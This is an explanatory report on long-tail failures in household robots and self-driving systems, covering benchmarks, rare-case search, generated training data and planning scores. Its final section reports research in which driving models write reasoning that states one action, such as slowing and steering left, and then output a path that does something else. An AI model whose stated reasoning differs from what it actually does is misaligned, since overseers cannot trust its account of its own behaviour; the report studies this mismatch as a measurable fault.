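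Some tests of π0.7 deliberately contradicted its training data. In the recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to do the reverse, earlier models tended to repeat what they had learned, a case of shortcut learning, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often. Success rates on tasks in the training data often exceeded 90%. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its dataset is now so large that it can't say for certain which tasks are new.

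Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. A trial failed if the robot left out any of the 13 to 15 toys in a living room, or if a person had to intervene even once for safety, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in only 9%.

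Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees progress in the results but also a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable housework.

### Changing one thing at a time

Homes differ in many ways at once, so these trials can't show which difference causes a failure. In simulation, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) adds seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a model trains only on the original demonstrations and then attempts each of 10,030 altered versions of the tasks once.

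*RoboSeed* (2026) tested a VLA called ABot-M0 this way. ABot-M0's success rate fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones, so failures became about six times as common. The table compares ABot-M0 with MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and with the model in *ΔWAM* (2026), which learns to predict both how a scene will change and what to do.

| What changed | ABot-M0 | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
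|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 65.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Starting position of the arm | 60.8% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

Camera changes greatly reduced all three models' success rates, while new backgrounds had little effect. Rearranging the objects or adding distracting ones reduced ΔWAM's success rate to 58.4%, its worst result, but MCF-Proto still succeeded 82.1% of the time.

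Moving the camera causes errors because it changes the relation between what the robot sees and how it should move, which new wallpaper does not. Suppose that in every demonstration, a mug in the middle of the image was 40 cm in front of the arm. A model can learn to reach 40 cm forward whenever a mug appears there. If someone then turns the camera, a mug in the middle of the image is no longer 40 cm in front of the arm, and the arm reaches for the wrong place. MCF-Proto reduces the problem by expressing movements relative to what the camera currently shows instead of in fixed room coordinates, and its largest gains came on camera and arm changes.

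A model can score well overall and still fail almost completely on one kind of change. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of 14 on LIBERO-Plus, but its success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points to 9.8% when the camera moved. Small differences in overall score mean little, because results for the same model vary between papers. For example, π0.5 scores 84.6% in this comparison and 85.7% in ΔWAM's.

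*RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change differ in severity, so the scores don't prove that one matters more than another. For example, turning a camera by a large angle is a bigger change than dimming a lamp slightly. Still, a wheeled robot never parks in exactly the same place twice, so its view of the kitchen counter always varies a little, and this everyday variation is an edge case if the demonstrations all used one viewpoint.

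### Sight, touch or control?

When a robot knocks over a glass, it may have misjudged the distance, failed to feel the contact or moved inaccurately. With modular software, engineers can check the output of each stage. In *From Modular Robotics Pipelines to Vision-Language-Action Systems*, Xiang (2026) divides the failures of one such system into errors in detecting the object, estimating its position and orientation, and planning the grasp. An end-to-end model lacks these stages, so a test often shows only whether the task succeeded, and engineers struggle to tell whether they need more data or a better model. However, Xiang finds that end-to-end models are better at recovering from failed attempts.

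Some failures have little to do with recognising objects. On Xiang's VLA-Replica benchmark, the π0.5 model had difficulty stacking one block on another, which requires precision, and pressing a button exactly three times, which requires memory.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a robot's failure. A VLA took bags of parts from a bin and put them into product boxes, and the team sorted the failures by what they observed. One category covers attempts in which the gripper did not reach deep enough, took hold at a poor angle or missed the empty part of the bag. A shallow reach could result from misjudging depth or from imprecise movement. The visible failure can also come later than its cause. In 15% of failed attempts, the bag did not go fully into the box, sometimes because of a poor initial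 grasp.

*From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) comes closer to separating the causes of failure. Its modular robot stocked supermarket shelves in 70 tasks involving 724 objects. The team examined perception separately and traced every failed pick to a classification error. They attributed most other failures to small errors in reading the printed markers that the robot used to position itself. But they also suspected that network delays had disrupted the images sent for classification, which might have caused some of the apparent recognition errors.

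Hudson and colleagues could compare sight with touch because the Amazon robot measures the free space in a bin as it pushes the contents aside. Estimates of that space from the cameras alone were 36 mm too low on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. When the robot also used touch data from earlier pushes, the average error almost disappeared, but the standard deviation fell only to 34 mm, so estimates for individual bins were still often several centimetres out.

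### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Most chores consist of many steps, and small failure rates add up. If a chore has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and the robot cannot recover from any of them, then:

chance of completing the chore = pⁿ

If a chore has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the chore 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the chore only 36% of the time. To complete the whole chore 99% of the time, it would have to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time.

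By the same formula, a robot that put away each toy with a probability of 94%, π0.5's score for unfamiliar objects, would clear a room of 14 toys only 42% of the time. Helix 2.5's 56% for whole chores may therefore reflect better performance on each object than π0.5's, although the trials used different objects and chores.

In practice, failures are often not independent. The supermarket robot had about ten objects per task and succeeded with just over 98% of them. At exactly 98%, the formula predicts that it would complete 81% of tasks. It completed 87%, partly because several failures sometimes occurred in the same task, which left more tasks without any.

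Retries can help much more. Let r be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo. If it gets one more attempt at each step, with the same chance of success, then:

chance of completing a step = p + (1 − p) × r × p

The table shows the effect on a chore with 20 steps.

| Success per attempt | No retry | Half of failures recoverable | All failures recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
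| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |

At Amazon, about 66% of failed attempts left the item safely in the gripper. If the robot kept trying until it either stowed the item or caused a defect, with the same odds each time, it would stow 94.7% of items instead of 85.86%. But the share that ended in a defect would rise from 4.8% to 5.3%, because the robot could drop an item on any retry.

The calculation is too optimistic for the long tail, where a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose that half of a robot's 1% failure rate is bad luck and the other half comes from objects it cannot handle at all, such as glasses that its depth camera doesn't detect. Even with unlimited retries, it would complete only about 90% of 20-step chores. To do better, it would have to change something between attempts, for example by looking from another angle or closing the gripper slowly until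 it touches the glass.

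## Can rare cases be found or generated and then trained away?

Some rare cases can be trained away. Engineers find recordings of a rare case, generate more if there are too few, retrain the model, and check that nothing else got worse. In the clearest published test, adding 500 generated video clips to a detector's training data raised the detector's recall on one rare kind of truck from 1% to 70% without lowering its average score on ordinary objects. Engineers disagree about whether this routine could fix the thousands of other rare cases.

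### Searching by words and pictures

An engineer who wants recordings of people on crutches usually can't look them up by label, because few driving datasets label crutches. Search software can compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a neural network computes from an image or a piece of text. Training on captioned images teaches the network to give an image and a fitting description similar embeddings. The software embeds every recorded image once, embeds the engineer's query, and ranks the images by cosine similarity:

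similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The query can be a phrase or a few example images, whose embeddings the software averages.

To measure how well this works, *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combines 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets. Annotators inspected every image for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, deer and firefighters, which took more than a minute per image and over 7,000 hours in total. Preselecting images with software would have been faster, but the benchmark would then have left out whatever the software missed. Thirty of the classes appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

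The benchmark scores each search by average precision, which is higher when the relevant images rank nearer the top. If a class has three relevant images and the search ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is the mean of the three, 60%. The table shows the mean average precision over all 90 classes for two of the eight models tested.

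| Model | Search by text | Search by five example images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| NARADIO | 14.3% | 8.3% |

NARADIO had the best score of any model without fine-tuning. It did far better than chance, since a random ranking would score well under 1% for classes this rare, but it still missed most of the images an engineer would be looking for. On a related measure, it averaged 17.9%. At that rate, if 50 test images contained a wheelchair, the first 50 results would include about nine of them. Nine images may be enough to start investigating a failure, but not to find out how varied it is.

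Small objects are the main difficulty. BLIP2's text search scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. A few numbers summarising a whole street contain little information about a ball at the far end. NARADIO computes a separate embedding for each of 4,096 patches of the image and ranks the image by its best-matching patch, which helps it find small objects.

The models also confused related ideas. Searches for cows returned road signs with cows on them, searches for medical staff returned ambulances, and the models mistook a dirty windscreen for fog. Most models had trouble telling an open car boot from a closed one. A search for a worker holding a stop sign could similarly return workers only standing next to one.

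Search speed is less of a problem. BLIP2 searched the test set in 0.28 seconds with an optimised index, and in 2022 Mobileye described language-based search over about 200 petabytes of driving data.

### Searching for events with a program

A single image can't show that a car is cutting across three lanes. For events like this, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, had a language model write a small search program. Their dataset pairs 10,000 descriptions with 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, each 15 to 20 seconds long. Suppose the description is "vehicle turning left with at least two pedestrians in front of it". The search runs as follows:

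1. A tracker converts the camera and lidar data into 3D tracks, which give each object's class and its position over time.
2. The language model receives the description and a list of ready-made functions, which test for things like turning, changing lanes or facing another object.
3. It writes a program that takes all the vehicles, keeps those turning left, and then keeps those with two or more pedestrians ahead.
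4. The program runs on the tracks and returns the matching vehicles and the times at which they match.

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a method finds the right objects, follows each one without mixing it up with another, and picks the right moments. The table compares the program with two simpler methods, first on a real tracker's output and then on tracks that people labelled.

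| Method | Tracker's output | Human-labelled tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every object of the right class | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare a cropped image of each object with the text | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Run a generated program | 50.1 | 64.8 |

Cropped images do badly because each shows a single object at a single moment, so the comparison misses motion and other road users.

However, the benchmark favours the program. A language model produced 9,880 of the 10,000 descriptions by combining 28 basic functions, and the search method draws on the same kind of list. The method fails when a description involves something the functions don't cover, such as rain. Davidson and colleagues also consider it too slow for real use.

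A more basic limit is that the program can only search what the tracker detected. If the detector missed a person lying in the road, there is no track to find, yet this is the kind of recording an engineer most needs. Searching the images directly avoids this problem.

Newer systems combine the two approaches. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added functions that query a VLM about weather, traffic lights or cargo. Their system also runs each program on real recordings, summarises what it retrieved and uses the language model to correct mistakes, such as searching for cars in front of bicycles instead of bicycles in front of cars. With these and other changes, the score on the validation set rose from 22.1 to 35.0. *SMc2f* (2026) saves time by first filtering the recordings with a coarser search.

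The best score in the 2026 challenge was 38.5, down from 53.4 a year earlier. The drop probably comes from a change in the queries or the scoring, because Cao and colleagues' starting point scored only 22.1, even though it used a newer language model than the system that scored 50.1 in RefAV and tracks from the same team's tracker.

### Generating what the fleet never recorded

If a search finds three recordings of a rare case, engineers can try to make more with a world model. This is a neural network that generates what the sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. Older simulators rebuild a recorded street in 3D and replay it. They are accurate near the original route, but their images degrade when the simulated car strays too far from it, because the cameras never recorded those views.

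Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the simulated car drives, moving road users and altering the road layout, or describing a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

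The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. They look realistic, but a convincing video of an elephant can still have the wrong lidar returns or show the animal moving unnaturally. Waymo has few if any real encounters to compare it with. The announcement gives no measurements of how training or testing in these scenes has changed the car's driving.

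### The tree-hauling truck

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, did measure an effect, though on a detector and not on a complete driving system. Their rare case was a truck carrying large trees. Seen from behind, branches hide almost the whole vehicle, so it looks more like a hedge than a truck. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They proceeded as follows:

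1. They trained a world model on about 40,000 ordinary ten-second sequences. Its inputs include a 3D box for each object, a class, a reference image and a text description.
2. They adapted it to the truck by training a small set of extra weights for a few hundred steps. Half of this training data was the rare clips and half was ordinary driving, so that the model would not forget how to generate other scenes.
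3. They generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks.
4. They trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 generated ones.

| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | mAP on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The first detector found one of the 99 labelled boxes around tree-hauling trucks in the test data, and the second found 69. Generated clips made up only 1% of the second detector's training set. This is strong evidence that generated data can fix a specific blind spot.

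This result is weaker evidence about trucks that look different from those in the original clips. One truck can account for many boxes as it moves through a recording, and since the team had so few clips, the 99 boxes may show only a handful of vehicles. Cheng and colleagues don't state whether any of these trucks appeared in the clips they used to adapt the world model. If some did, the detector may partly have learned to recognise those particular trucks. The team also didn't train a third detector on the real clips with the rare ones repeated many times. That comparison would show how much of the gain required a world model.

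Generated clips don't need to be labelled by hand, because the engineer specifies where each object should be. But if the model doesn't put the right object there, the label is wrong and the detector learns the mistake. Cheng and colleagues had a VLM check close-up crops of ordinary generated objects. It recognised the specified kind of object in 90.6% of them, compared with 95.4% for real video. The crops matched their text descriptions 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for real video.

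The method also handles one case at a time. If the tail contained 10,000 kinds of case and each needed 500 clips, engineers would have to generate five million clips, 100 times the number of real ones. They therefore have to decide which cases are worth the effort.

### Training on the worst scenario

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose scenario boosting, a rule for choosing rare cases to train on. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which rare scenes barely affect. Classical boosting trains in rounds and gives more weight to examples the model previously got wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this as minimising the loss on the single worst example. They object that one wrong label can then dominate training, and that reweighting can't add variety that the training set lacks.

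Scenario boosting minimises the loss on the worst scenario instead:

min over θ, max over s, of E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here f is the model, θ stands for its weights, s is a nameable scenario, such as "motorcycle rider lying in the road", and G(s) is a source of many variations on it. E is the average over those variations. The table applies the three rules to two imaginary models with made-up losses.

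| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in ordinary driving | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Loss on fallen riders (1 scene in 100,000) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Loss on one mislabelled photo | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average loss** | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| **Loss on the worst example** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Loss on the worst scenario** | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Model A has the lower average loss, even though it nearly always fails to handle a fallen rider. Comparing the models on their worst single example doesn't distinguish them, because both disagree with the same wrong label. Model B has the lower loss when each model is judged on its worst scenario. The mislabelled photo has little effect on this comparison, because other photos of the same scenario have correct labels. The formula doesn't include how often a scenario occurs, which is how the method is meant to avoid the signal-to-noise problem that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua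 describe for ordinary training.

Ignoring frequency has drawbacks. Taken literally, the formula gives an aeroplane on the road, one of the article's examples, as much weight as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Training could also keep focusing on scenes with no single right answer, such as the junction where drivers split evenly between left and right. Even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.69 there under the usual logarithmic loss. More training can't reduce that loss, which might remain the highest of any scenario. The article doesn't explain how to exclude such cases.

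### How Meteor handles a partly hidden pedestrian

At Mobileye, the job of finding the worst scenario falls to Meteor, an AI agent that searches millions of hours of driving data. A VLM has already written a description of about 120 words for each clip and scored it for properties such as rarity and visibility. Meteor can search these along with the embeddings of clips, single frames and individual objects. One of the article's examples begins with pedestrians that a detector ranked too low:

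1. Meteor examines the failures and proposes a cause. In this case, the detector seems to need to see a head, a torso and legs, so it underrates people who are partly hidden or wearing bulky clothes.
2. It writes search queries to find similar people, including "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It ranks the results again and selects the most informative ones.
4. It runs the detector on them. If the loss is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation.
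5. It passes the selected examples on for training.

If there aren't enough real examples, a simulator called Genario generates more. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it can recreate a failure in darkness, rain, snow or glare and change the position of the obstacle.

Step 4 can show that a weakness is real without showing that Meteor has found its cause. Partly hidden people are harder to detect than average for many reasons, including that they often stand in clutter and have fewer visible pixels. A better test would compare them with fully visible people who take up the same number of pixels in equally cluttered scenes. If the detector did just as badly on the fully visible people, hidden legs would not be the explanation, and training on more examples of them might not help much.

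The process also depends on the search in step 2. SearchAD suggests that small and unusual objects are hard to find this way, although Mobileye's index is richer than the ones in that benchmark because it includes embeddings of individual objects.

Mobileye has published the formula, the steps and a selection of example images. It has not published the detector's recall on partly hidden pedestrians before and after training, the number of scenarios Meteor has found, or the share of Meteor's proposed explanations that were right. The claims that Meteor works automatically on a massive scale and rapidly improves performance come from the company itself. M4World's result makes them more plausible because it shows that training on a concentrated set of examples can work, but people chose the scenario in that case.

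### Checking for side effects

Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other scenes, so a fix for one case can cause failures in another. mAP barely changed in the M4World test, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. With ten classes, for example, mAP would still rise by 0.1 points if one class lost 5 points and the other nine gained about 0.7 each.

Training on a rare case could also cause false alarms. A detector that has learned that a mass of branches can be a truck might start to report roadside hedges as trucks and make the car brake for them. These errors don't lower recall, and mAP on ordinary data might barely change if the test set contains few hedges close to the road. To catch them, engineers would need to test the detector on scenes that resemble the rare case but don't contain it. They would also need to keep a test set for every case already fixed and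 rerun them all after each round of training.

### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Their best argument is that one name can cover many scenes. "Partly hidden pedestrian" applies to people behind vans, hedges, umbrellas and shopping trolleys, so engineers don't have to list every combination. Mobileye also limits Meteor's goal by leaving out "black swans", which the company describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions.

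Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. Many depend on local knowledge, such as the chairs that residents of some cities use to reserve parking spaces, or the crowds of children out on Halloween. The world also keeps changing, so a complete list would soon be out of date. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations but not to be enough. Retraining may fail even on a case that engineers have identified, as it did with Waymo's cars and school buses. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because it is hard to work out which data will correct a behavior.

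The two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that some risk will remain and disagree only about how much. Koopman says the relevant question is whether engineers can catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not whether they can catch every one. Mobileye concedes that some risk will remain when it excludes black swans.

Whether rare cases can be trained away depends on how failures are spread across kinds of case. In an earlier presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz described two scenarios. In the optimistic one, fixing a few rare events removes much of the total probability, while in the pessimistic one, each fix makes no noticeable difference. The table shows what share of failures would remain under three assumptions if engineers fixed the most common kinds first and every fix worked completely. As before, β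 measures how quickly frequency falls with rank.

| Spread of failures | After 100 fixes | After 1,000 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| β = 1.25 | 27% | 15% |
| 10,000 equally common kinds | 99% | 90% |

A company could find out which row is closest to the truth by sorting its failures into kinds and counting how many kinds have occurred only once. By a standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly:

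number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of failures

If a fleet has had 1,000 failures and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, about 30% of the next failures will be of a new kind. If that percentage and the failure rate per mile both fell steadily as the fleet grew and engineers fixed the known kinds, that would support Mobileye's view. New kinds appearing at a constant rate per mile would support Koopman's. Someone would have to define the kinds in advance, because a category as broad as "unusual object in the road" would make almost any failure look familiar and give engineers little idea of what to train on.

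Companies also need to show whether their fixes last. For each named scenario, a company could set aside real recordings from places that neither the search nor the simulator had used, and report the failure rate before the fix, after it and in later software releases. Mobileye's articles contain neither kind of figure. Both kinds would need to account for severity, since a hundred unnecessary stops for a man in a stop-sign T-shirt matter less than one missed pedestrian.

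## Do models pretrained on web images and text cope better with rare driving scenes?

Models pretrained on web images and text recognise some things that driving data barely covers, but it is less clear that they drive better in rare scenes. A fleet may never have recorded a boat that has slid off its trailer, but the web has many pictures of boats and trailers and plenty of text about accidents. A vision-language model (VLM) trained on such data might therefore work out what has happened and how a driver should respond. Web data helped π0.5, a household robot model, with unfamiliar objects.

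The hope that pretraining on web images and text will help with rare driving scenes depends on the model both recognising rare objects and choosing the right action. Koopman's stop sign example shows that recognising an object doesn't guarantee choosing the right action.

### Recognising rare objects

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) compared GroundingDINO, a web-pretrained detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, with detectors built to learn from a few examples. The specialised detectors first learned 60 of the 80 classes in COCO, a general image dataset, and then received 30 examples of each of the other 20. The best of them reached an average precision (AP) of 33.1, while GroundingDINO scored 48.3 without any training on COCO. On the 20 new classes alone, GroundingDINO scored 54.3 and the best specialised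 detector scored 14.2.

However, the "new" classes include people, cats and cars, which are common on the web. The comparison shows the value of a huge training set but little about how well models detect rare objects. Madan and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on nuImages, a driving dataset with 18 classes. Their detector was trained on several large image collections. It matched objects to class names using CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The table gives the detector's AP after fine-tuning (further training) on a few examples of each class.

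| Examples per class | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7 | 19.0 | 4.3 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 3.7 | 16.1 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 21.6 | 4.8 | 17.2 |

Pretraining made most of the difference, since a version that had learned only from COCO never reached 1.4 overall. Using six times as many fine-tuning examples barely helped the rare classes. Every class had the same number of examples, so a shortage of fine-tuning data can't explain the rare classes' lower scores. Some of them, such as debris, are catch-all categories that are hard to define, and false alarms lower AP more for rare classes.

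Some low scores arise because web-trained models and the test dataset define objects differently. In nuImages, a truck's cab and its trailer are separate objects, and a bicycle includes its rider. Web-trained models usually draw one box around the whole truck and leave the rider out of the bicycle's box. If the cab's box covers a quarter of the whole truck's box, the two have an intersection over union of only 25%, below the common minimum of 50%. This mismatch lowers the detector's average precision (AP), even though a car that steered clear of the larger box would still avoid the truck.

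Engineers can reduce the mismatch by rewording the prompt. Adding synonyms raised the detector Detic's mAP from 14.4 to 14.9. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes a more systematic method that picks the wording with the highest precision for each class on labelled images, then fine-tunes GroundingDINO on the few pictures in the annotators' guidelines.

When a detector is fine-tuned on a few examples, a picture chosen for its motorcycle may also show unlabelled cars. Ordinary training treats those cars as background and penalises the detector for finding them. Madan and colleagues changed the loss to account for this. In a competition they ran in 2024, the winning team beat their baseline by 23.3 points, so the scores in the table are well below what is possible.

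*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) tested detectors on 100 datasets of things uncommon on the web, including X-rays, aerial photographs and industrial parts. GroundingDINO scored 49.2 mAP on an earlier collection from the same website but about 16 on this one, and below 2 on some medical datasets. Fine-tuning on ten examples per class worked better than showing a model examples in the prompt. Written instructions helped one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably worse.

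Newer models would probably score higher. But Robicheaux and colleagues argue that some things will always be missing from pretraining because they are private or appeared after it ended. On the road, these could include a new type of delivery robot or a temporary sign one city has just introduced.

### Choosing an action

Three datasets test whether a model plans a good path through a rare scene. In each, the model plans about five seconds of driving from a recording, and other road users don't react to the plan.

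| Dataset | Size | What gets a scene in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | It fits a category such as cut-ins or debris, and a reviewer agrees | 4 to 10 |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | Something unusual changes how the car drives | 0 to 100 |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Mostly roadworks, closures, accidents, bad weather, night or fast overtaking | 0 to 10 |

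For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues had people find the moment in each scene when the car must decide something, and rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. Raters took off two points for a serious fault, such as a near miss, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A model's path earns a score from each rated path according to how close it comes:

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. Above about 25 mph, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the direction of travel. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore has an r of 1.2 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The final score is the model's best among the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, with a minimum of 4.

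A model gets the minimum score of 4 if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left, but also if it finds a safe path that nobody rated. The average score therefore doesn't separate many harmless deviations from a few fatal ones.

The 2025 results only weakly favour VLMs. Among the systems that Xu and colleagues describe, a VLM called Poutine scored highest, at 7.99, but two other VLMs scored 7.74 and 7.56. Two planners without a language model scored 7.78 and 7.72. Swin-Trajectory, a small image network, scored 7.54, slightly more than the baseline, which was a version of Google's Gemini Flash fine-tuned on the dataset. Poutine's reinforcement learning also used the benchmark's own score as the reward, which gave it an advantage unrelated to web knowledge.

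### Rare only if the car reacts

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose their scenes by a stricter rule. An unusual object counts only if it changes the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, wait or change lanes. A sofa in the lane counts if the car has to steer around it, but one on the pavement that the car drives past normally doesn't. Koopman's hand-held stop sign would also count, since the driver has to wait for it.

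To apply the rule, a VLM processed more than 100,000 half-minute clips from the self-driving company Motional. For each clip, it described the scene and the car's behaviour, assessed whether anything unusual had influenced the car, and gave a score from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 82% of them.

The rule removes scenes that are odd but irrelevant to driving. It can also remove scenes where the driver should have reacted but didn't, for example because they failed to notice a child about to step into the road. These scenes may be among the most useful for a safety test.

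*Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, Motional, 2026) reports that the 105 hours of clips came from 10,000 hours of human driving. That is about 1% of the hours, compared with 0.03% of the miles that Xu and colleagues searched. The teams' roads may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the size of the long tail depends heavily on who defines it.

The nuReasoning planning score is:

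score = 100 × no collision × on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. A path scores 77 if it avoids collisions, stays on the road, and gets 0.9 for progress, 1 for comfort and 0.6 for similarity. If the same path causes a collision, it scores 0. The table shows each model's average score.

| Model | Training | Score |
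|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | Other driving data | 50.5 |
| UniAD (no language model) | nuReasoning | 55.7 |
| DiffusionDrive (no language model) | nuReasoning | 57.9 |
| AutoVLA (VLA) | nuReasoning | 59.1 |
| nuVLA (VLA) | nuReasoning, human paths only | 65.0 |
| nuVLA (VLA) | nuReasoning, human paths and written reasoning | 73.1 |

The two versions of nuVLA give the cleanest comparison, because they use the same network and the same clips. The second version also learned from annotations about where things are, why the driver acted as they did and what might have happened otherwise, and it scored 8 points higher. Both versions start from the same pretrained VLM, so the gain comes from the annotations rather than from web knowledge. Alpamayo 1.5, which also builds on a VLM but was not trained on this dataset, came last.

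General VLMs have particular trouble with distances. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about scene geometry correctly, but only 4% of its numerical answers were close enough to count as correct. Fine-tuning on nuReasoning raised another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 41% to 92% on the multiple-choice questions and from 3% to 37% on the numerical ones. Even then, none of its five-second predictions of another object's path had an average error of a metre or less.

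### The newest models on KITScenes LongTail

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded the KITScenes LongTail scenarios in and around three German cities and in the Black Forest. They judged rarity partly against nuScenes. For example, they counted night driving as rare because 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight. Night driving is an edge case for a model trained on nuScenes, but it is hardly part of the long tail.

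A path scores 10 if it resembles an expert's, 7 if the speed is wrong, 4 if it ignores the driving instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it ends in a crash. Jerky or winding paths lose a point or two, and a path that matches none of these reference paths gets 3.5. The table shows nine of the thirteen models that Wagner and colleagues tested. The last two columns concern the reasoning that some models write before driving.

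| Model | Type | Score | Scenes where the path matches all stated actions | Score if the car carries out the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving, no written reasoning | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | Driving, no written reasoning | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | Driving | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robots and other machines | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 |
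| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 |

The three general models provide some of the best evidence that web pretraining helps with rare driving scenes. They received a single front-facing image, the car's past path and an instruction, and had no task-specific training. They still outscored UniAD and DMAD, which were built for driving. But UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer driving model without web pretraining might do better.

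Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. AutoVLA is an exception, since it scored lower than UniAD and DMAD. None of the models did well. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average, but its median score was 3.5, so its typical path didn't fit any of the references well.

### Stating one action and taking another

In one scenario, the right side of the car's lane is closed ahead. The model's written reasoning includes the closure and the conclusion that the car should slow down and steer slightly left. But the model then outputs a path that continues straight at the same speed.

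Wagner and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement as follows:

1. The written reasoning contains four actions: one for speed and one for steering in the first three seconds, and the same again for the last two.
2. A small language model turns each action into an embedding and matches it to the closest entry on a fixed list, such as "decelerate slightly".
3. Simple rules classify the path in the same terms. Below 60 km/h, for example, a sideways shift of less than 0.5 metres counts as straight, and 0.5 to 1.5 metres counts as steering slightly.
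4. The coherence score is the share of the four actions that match.

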